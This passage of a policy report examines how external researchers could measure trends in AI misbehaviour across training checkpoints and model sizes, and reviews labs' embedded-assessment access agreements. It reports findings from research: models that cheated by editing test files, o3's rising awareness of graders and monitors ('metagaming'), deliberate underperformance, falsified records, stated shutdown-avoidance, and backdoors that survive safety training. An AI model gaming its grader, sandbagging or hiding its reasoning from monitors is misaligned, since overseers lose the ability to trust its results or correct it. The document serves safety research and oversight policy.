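*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also includes an experiment that needed no access to closed models. Redwood Research had used RL to train two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks where a solution counted as correct if it passed the tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. The paper compares each model before and after this training, using the choice between comprehensions and loops.

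| Model | Mean grader gap before | Mean grader gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Anyone with enough computing power could have done this, and Apollo has published the invented documents. Public models are therefore enough to develop the method, and to show that a finished open-weight model can already favour the grader and that RL which rewards cheating can strengthen this tendency.

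The two public models are a poor guide to how much the behavior strengthened in o3. The same kind of training raised one model's score by 53 points and the other's by 13. The comparison is not quite fair to Kimi, because what OpenAI's grader rewards or its leadership wants is less relevant to that model. Even so, an outsider would have had no grounds for choosing either number to predict the change in a closed model.

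The o3 run also differed in that the model became more sensitive to the grader with little observed cheating, whereas Redwood's models did so after cheating had repeatedly earned reward. OpenAI reports that successful cheating stayed very rare across o3's training tasks during the period these checkpoints cover. Researchers could only have learned of this difference from snapshots of a real production run and the developer's records of it.

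Researchers could get a closer public substitute by running the same test across the RL checkpoints that Ai2 released with Olmo 3. If the grader gap grew there too, the o3 result would look less like a peculiarity of one company. If it didn't, the first thing to examine would be how the two runs' RL differed.

### Awareness of tests and oversight

Apollo and OpenAI reported the earliest finding from the o3 run, on evaluation awareness, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it was probably taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the capability-focused RL. The run contained no alignment tasks, so the model had not practised on similar tests. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero throughout.

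*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) examined a broader category of reasoning, "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring that the task itself does not mention. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code is metagaming, even if it reaches no conclusion about whether it is in training or in use. The full post, which OpenAI published, reports that metagaming increased on capability tests as well as alignment tests. A researcher who had looked only for explicit remarks about alignment tests would have missed the increase on capability tests.

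Metagaming is a loose category. A model receives only text, so considering where that text came from and who will read the answer can be sensible. Metagaming also did not reliably lead to bad behaviour. In one test, a model is told to give a review board a copy of answers it gave in private. Reasoning about oversight increased in this test, but the rate of falsified answers ended roughly where it began.

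In one of the study's tests, the model learns that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. Several measures of evaluation awareness rose during RL in that version, but not in a version where a score below the threshold blocks deployment. Researchers would have reported either a marked trend or none, depending on which version they used.

Late in the run, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. The team found these words only by reading many transcripts. An automatic search based on the early checkpoint's wording would undercount metagaming in the late checkpoint, and outsiders who received only scores would be unlikely to notice.

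Outside researchers could not have obtained these figures from public models. They can test whether a finished model can tell when it is being evaluated, as studies of open-weight models have done, but they could not have shown that o3 developed this awareness before safety training.

### From the late checkpoint to the released model

The same post compares the late checkpoint with the released version of o3, which went through safety training after that checkpoint. The two models had very different results on three of the tests.

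| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Incentive to score badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Metagaming fell by an average of about 8 points across the three, but no individual change was close to that average. OpenAI calls the increase in the second row rare, but it shows that safety training does not simply switch this reasoning off. A single before-and-after pair can precisely measure a change in one model without showing how large the change would be on another test.

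The case in the third row worries Apollo most, because safety training may have removed the reasoning or only hidden it, and OpenAI and Apollo had not yet been able to tell which. Outsiders with only the released model would have seen a rate of 0.7% and had no reason to ask whether the reasoning was still there.

Ordinary use provides little evidence either. In a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 1 in 10,000 conversations. In ChatGPT, the rate was about 3 in 10,000 model turns.

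### Developers' comparisons of their own models

Developers have sometimes published such comparisons without involving outsiders. The best-known early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez, Ringer and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, and used these to test Anthropic models. The models formed both a size sweep, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and a checkpoint series, from zero to 1,000 steps of RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

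Larger models were more sycophantic, and more RL training made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. Both trends come from short questions put to models far weaker than those of 2026, so their main value now is as a precedent, since they show that Anthropic was willing to publish unflattering results across its own model sizes and training lengths.

Because the questions were public, outsiders could try them on other models. The blogger nostalgebraist ran the sycophancy questions on base models that OpenAI then offered through its API, and reported the result in a 2023 post titled *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*. Anthropic's largest models, by contrast, had been strongly sycophantic even without RL. Since how sycophancy changed with model size differed between the two companies, researchers could not have used public models in place of Anthropic's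 sweep or generalized from that sweep to the whole industry.

Some questions about model size depend less on how a particular developer trained its models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted back doors in Anthropic models of several sizes and found that the largest kept them most persistently through safety training. Outside researchers could run much the same experiment on an open-weight model family, because they would plant the behaviour themselves.

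The newest comparisons are between stages of training rather than model sizes. They appear in the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic publishes with its models, and Højmark and colleagues cite two from 2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal distinction between tasks that are easy to cheat on and those that are hard to cheat on grew stronger over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

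These results matter because a second developer obtained them with different tools. But they measure whether a model notices its grader, and a model can do that without trying to please the grader. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures also can't be compared directly.

### From one run to several generations

One training run is enough to show that sensitivity to the grader can grow during a flagship model's reinforcement learning even when the developer sees little cheating, and that written signs of reasoning about the grader can nearly vanish on some tests before release. An auditor can respond by testing checkpoints from the next run.

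Researchers studying trends cannot yet do much with this result, because the published charts give only the order of the four checkpoints, not the RL compute used for each. The gap in the promise test grew by 62 points per tenfold increase in RL compute if the late checkpoint had 10 times as much as the early one, but by 31 points if it had 100 times as much. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the ratio. Even then, the slope would describe only one training recipe, because all four checkpoints come from the same model. OpenAI says metagaming also increased during more recent RL runs, but it gives no figures.

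The studies are also limited because OpenAI and Apollo agreed on the projects and wrote them up together, and nobody else can rerun the tests on the o3 checkpoints. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so there is less reason to suspect that the company suppressed bad news in this case. But readers cannot know which other runs or behaviours the two organisations could have studied and did not. Apollo also has an interest in showing that checkpoints are worth inspecting.

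A comparison across generations would need the same test at a similar point in several flagships' training, and the test may not measure the same thing in each model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* acknowledges that more capable models may realise that someone has planted a belief in them, and that a small gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to convince it. Suppose the gap were 78 points in o3 and 30 in a successor. The successor might care less about its grader, or it might be better at spotting invented memos. To find out, researchers could train a copy of each generation to please the grader, as the team did with gpt-oss-120b, and check that the test still detects the reward-seeking. They would need permission to fine-tune every flagship in the comparison.

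## What existing access arrangements allow

OpenAI and Apollo Research could study o3's training only because OpenAI gave the project access to several unreleased checkpoints. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further by agreeing to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Both companies designed these agreements for audits, so a researcher studying trends has to check which models each agreement covers and whether the assessors may publish enough detail for anyone to fit a trend line.

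### Testing before a release

The oldest arrangement gives outsiders a model for a short time before launch. Between early March and late June 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work. The snapshots were in effect a short checkpoint series. But red teamers look for new problems in whatever way seems promising, and if different people try different prompts on each snapshot, their results can't show how the frequency of a behaviour changed during training.

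More recent testers have worked with fewer models. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among its testers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had one week with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

A week is long enough for a simple automatic test. If SecureBio had run 1,000 conversations on each checkpoint and found some behaviour in 10% of them on one and 15% on the other, the 5-point difference would have had a standard error of about 1.5 points. Identifying what caused the difference is harder. Two checkpoints saved shortly before launch may differ only in some late adjustment to the safety training.

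In June 2026, METR (2026) received API access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version it calls "railfree", along with the model's raw chain of thought. The name suggests that some safeguards were removed, but the railfree version could be either a helpful-only model or the finished model without its filters. Comparing it with the final checkpoint would measure the effect of safety training in the first case and the effect of the filters in the second. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication.

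Apollo Research tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. It compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, according to *Scheming research*, a list of Apollo's work. This is the closest routine pre-release testing comes to a trend study. If Apollo keeps its tests unchanged, each launch adds another score. But each new model also has a new training recipe, so the scores would form a flagship record. In the worked example, a flagship record of four models gave the slope a standard error of 8.9 points.

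### One month with four developers

METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. METR examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could deliberately cause harm there, considering what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might attempt them, and whether they would have the opportunity.

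METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, the companies had no other editorial control. METR also stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions at any company's request, except where the report notes otherwise. This helps readers because a redaction that changes the conclusion is much worse than one that hides a product name.

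The exercise gave trend researchers one time point per developer. A line through the four scores would mean very little because the companies differ in much more than compute.

Repeating the pilot would help, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose METR ran the same tests on four successive generations of models from all four companies, with each generation using about 3.2 times as much compute as the last. On the assumptions of the worked example, the average slope would have a standard error of 4.9 points, slightly larger than the 4.4 points from five developers' public flagship records. The benefit would come from METR testing unreleased models, reading their full reasoning, and scoring everything in the same way. In June, OpenAI sent METR updated answers to key claims from the pilot's questionnaire.

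### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October 2026, after talks in which evaluators and developers disagreed over who would control publication. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

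Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge in public |
| Third | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

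Excluding model architecture matters for a size sweep, because a description of a model's architecture normally shows how many parameters it has. But if Anthropic labelled the models with their relative compute, METR would lose only the ability to check that they share a design.

Whether METR will see such models depends on what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see. Those teams evidently see some evidence from training, since Anthropic's system cards report what its models did during RL. But employee-level access on an assessment team doesn't necessarily include the small pilot models that another team trains to plan the next run.

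METR's rights to publish appear to be real. In May, before the new agreement, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey Anthropic relied on. According to its list of updates, METR published two more reviews, on 20 October and 5 November, of sections of the August report. In these reviews, METR judges whether a company's argument about risk holds up, which requires a lot of confidential information but not a series of models.

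### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what an assessor may receive, depending on the assessment: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. The list does not include smaller models trained with the same recipe as a flagship model.

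METR's part looks most useful for trend research. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI intends METR to search OpenAI's largest RL run to date for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run and sample relevant checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and records from the monitoring system.

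METR could use those materials to plot a behaviour over the course of RL, as the o3 studies did for an older model, and to check whether the model behaved the same way in training as in a test. To report a slope, METR would also have to publish the checkpoints' relative RL compute, which the o3 charts left out and OpenAI could again treat as confidential.

METR still had only a preliminary agreement to do a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. The assessment would follow a three-week exercise, reported in October, in which an employee of METR and another of Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

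Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. The researchers will study whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

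For the first stage, OpenAI promised a selection of released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. These records resemble the process log that Apollo asked for in July. Apollo may also explain publicly what conditions it worked under and how those conditions limited its conclusions.

One condition is that Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that one checkpoint had received ten times as much RL compute as another, Apollo could publish the ratio only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found it in a log. Apollo may report a refusal to confirm, so readers would know why the ratio, and any slope that depends on it, is missing.

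Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed access terms. Starting in early December, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. They will use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside the company, and may run some of their own tests on them. They can also read raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs.

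OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

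Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The ban on internal-only results harms a trend study more than the redactions do, because it removes the newest model. In the worked example, the four released flagships are spaced half an order of magnitude apart in compute. If the internal model is another half order of magnitude beyond them, the slope has a standard error of 6.3 points with all five scores and 8.9 with only the four released models. Outsiders can already query most released models, so Transluce can mainly add public evidence from their raw reasoning and from OpenAI's own tests.

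Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will instead monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of its findings. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Employee-like access

Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators in September. Transluce itself writes that its arrangement is not comparable to such access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;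 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve team members, choose whom assessors talk to and set different terms for each assessor. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but most of the article's factual points match the assessors' own announcements.

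OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Thezvi considers the four assessors good choices and is glad the work is happening, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI connects the programme to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments of safety controls.

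The terms also fall short of what some governance researchers had recommended. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, recommends continuous assessments, whereas Transluce's arrangement is for six weeks and Apollo's is for four months. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, and that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

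Most of these complaints matter more to an auditor than to a trend researcher, but restrictions on talking to staff could hurt both. Either one has to know that a set of smaller models exists before asking for it, and the people who know are likely to be pretraining engineers, who may not be among the staff approved for an alignment study.

### The terms side by side

| Assessor | Models covered | Time | Off limits | Control of publication | Could it support a trend study? |
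|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Before launch | Anything beyond the API and supplied documents | OpenAI approved the post | Only across generations, one model at a time |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models of four developers | One month | Not stated | METR, but companies approved the non-public evidence | Only if repeated for several generations |
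| METR at Anthropic | Not listed; access similar to that of risk assessment teams | Not stated | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | METR, with narrow redactions | Possibly, if Anthropic supplies several models and their relative compute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Not stated | Whatever lies outside a narrow scope | Anthropic must approve | No |
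| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and a set of training checkpoints | Four months | Items withheld for security, secrecy or feasibility | Apollo, with redactions and the rule on conversations | Yes, over training; no, across sizes |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints from the largest RL run | Not stated | Other runs, in the first phase | Not stated | Yes, over RL; no, across sizes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Six weeks | Models and tests that OpenAI has not approved | Transluce, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Only on released models |
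| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and training runs | Not stated | Not stated | Goodfire will publish some findings | Unlikely, since its work is mainly for OpenAI |

### What the EU Code asks for

The agreements are voluntary, but European rules already push developers to share one of the disputed kinds of model. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has not.

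Its chapter on safety and security covers outside evaluation both before and after release. After release, signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

1. the most capable version of the model on the market, with regard to the risk in question;
2. that version's chain of thought, if it has one;
3. the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

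Developers can provide this access through an API, on their premises or on hardware they supply. They choose evaluators using published criteria and promise not to retaliate against those who test in good faith and publish their findings. A developer can skip the commitment for a model it can show is as safe as one already assessed. For evaluations before release, the Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5, about a quarter of that.

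Items 1 and 3 together provide two models from one developer, one with safety training and one without most of it. This is close to the matched pairs in the worked example, which used pairs from five developers to estimate the average effect of safety training with a standard error of 2.8 points. The real pairs may be less well matched than the example assumed, because developers often train a helpful-only model on a separate branch. If the correlation between the two versions were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the standard error would be 4.5 points. One evaluator would also have to get access from all five companies and run the same tests at each.

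The Code leaves "appropriate" access before release largely undefined. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (January 2026) try to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access into what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive about it and how much time they get. They combine these into three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the Code's different standards.

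| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some view of the model's workings or control over them | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: full use of the model's internals | Comprehensive |

The access levels describe how deeply an evaluator can examine one model, so they are little help in judging whether researchers can study trends across models. A researcher could estimate a slope with AL1 access to a size sweep, but not with AL3 access to a single flagship model.

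### No rule requires a size sweep

The Code's access provisions cover the model on the market and a less restricted version of it, but they don't require signatories to share smaller models built the same way or a series of checkpoints from training. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request API or source code access. That power covers the model under investigation. The Commission might argue that it needs the related smaller models to judge the risk, but the Act doesn't mention them.

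American state laws require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither gives outside researchers a right to use unreleased models, so anyone who wants a size sweep has to persuade a developer to share it.

### A precedent from Meta

Social scientists have tried research that depends on a company's consent. In 2020 Meta worked with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. The academics took no pay from Meta, the teams registered their plans in advance, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta's staff handled the raw data. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

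Meta had also agreed to let Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project from outside. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for later ones, because the academics were independent only with Meta's permission. Wagner also pointed out that outsiders can't tell what they are missing about a company's systems, and that the company has little incentive to tell them everything.

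A dispute over one of the papers shows how this can affect a result. Researchers had switched some Facebook users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one and compared the two groups over about three months. Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. If so, the usual feed in the study was not the one users normally saw. The published comparison could be accurate and still mislead readers who applied it to other years.

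A size sweep carries the same risk. A developer could give researchers five models that it trained with unusually careful safety data, perhaps for good reasons. The researchers would measure the trend across those five correctly, but it would not apply to the products on sale. Preregistration and editorial control, which the Meta project had, would not reveal this, so an embedded assessor would still have to check the training records.

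The European Union's Digital Services Act has since given vetted researchers a right to request internal data from very large platforms, including social media, to study systemic risks. A regulator decides whether each request is justified. Researchers have no comparable right to request access to AI developers' internal models.

### Comparing results across developers

Selected assessors at OpenAI can now work with checkpoint series. If OpenAI's safety training comes later in the run, some of the RL checkpoints will also be models from before safety training. Outsiders get versions with fewer safeguards through pre-release tests and, when the developer has signed the EU Code, through the Code. None of the terms the parties have described includes a size sweep.

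METR is the best placed to compare developers, since it has staff inside Anthropic, a planned assessment at OpenAI and a set of tests it has already used at four companies. Anthropic and OpenAI set a precedent for released models in summer 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models, with some external safeguards switched off, and they published the findings in parallel. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which covered sycophancy, self-preservation and support for misuse, among other behaviours. Each company could put the same questions to its own models and its rival's, avoiding one of the most common reasons why results from two developers don't match.

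The embedded assessments have no such common design yet. Apollo is looking for subversion in selected OpenAI models, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests, and METR's published reviews at Anthropic concern sections of a risk report. Even if the tests were identical, readers would need to know how much compute separates the checkpoints to compare trends. Suppose METR tests two checkpoints at each of two developers. A behaviour rises from 5% to 20% at the first developer while RL compute grows tenfold, and from 5% to 25% at the second while RL compute grows a hundredfold. The behaviour grows faster at the first developer, by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute compared with 10 at the second. If both companies redact the compute ratios, readers will see only rises of 15 and 20 points and conclude that the behaviour grows faster at the second.
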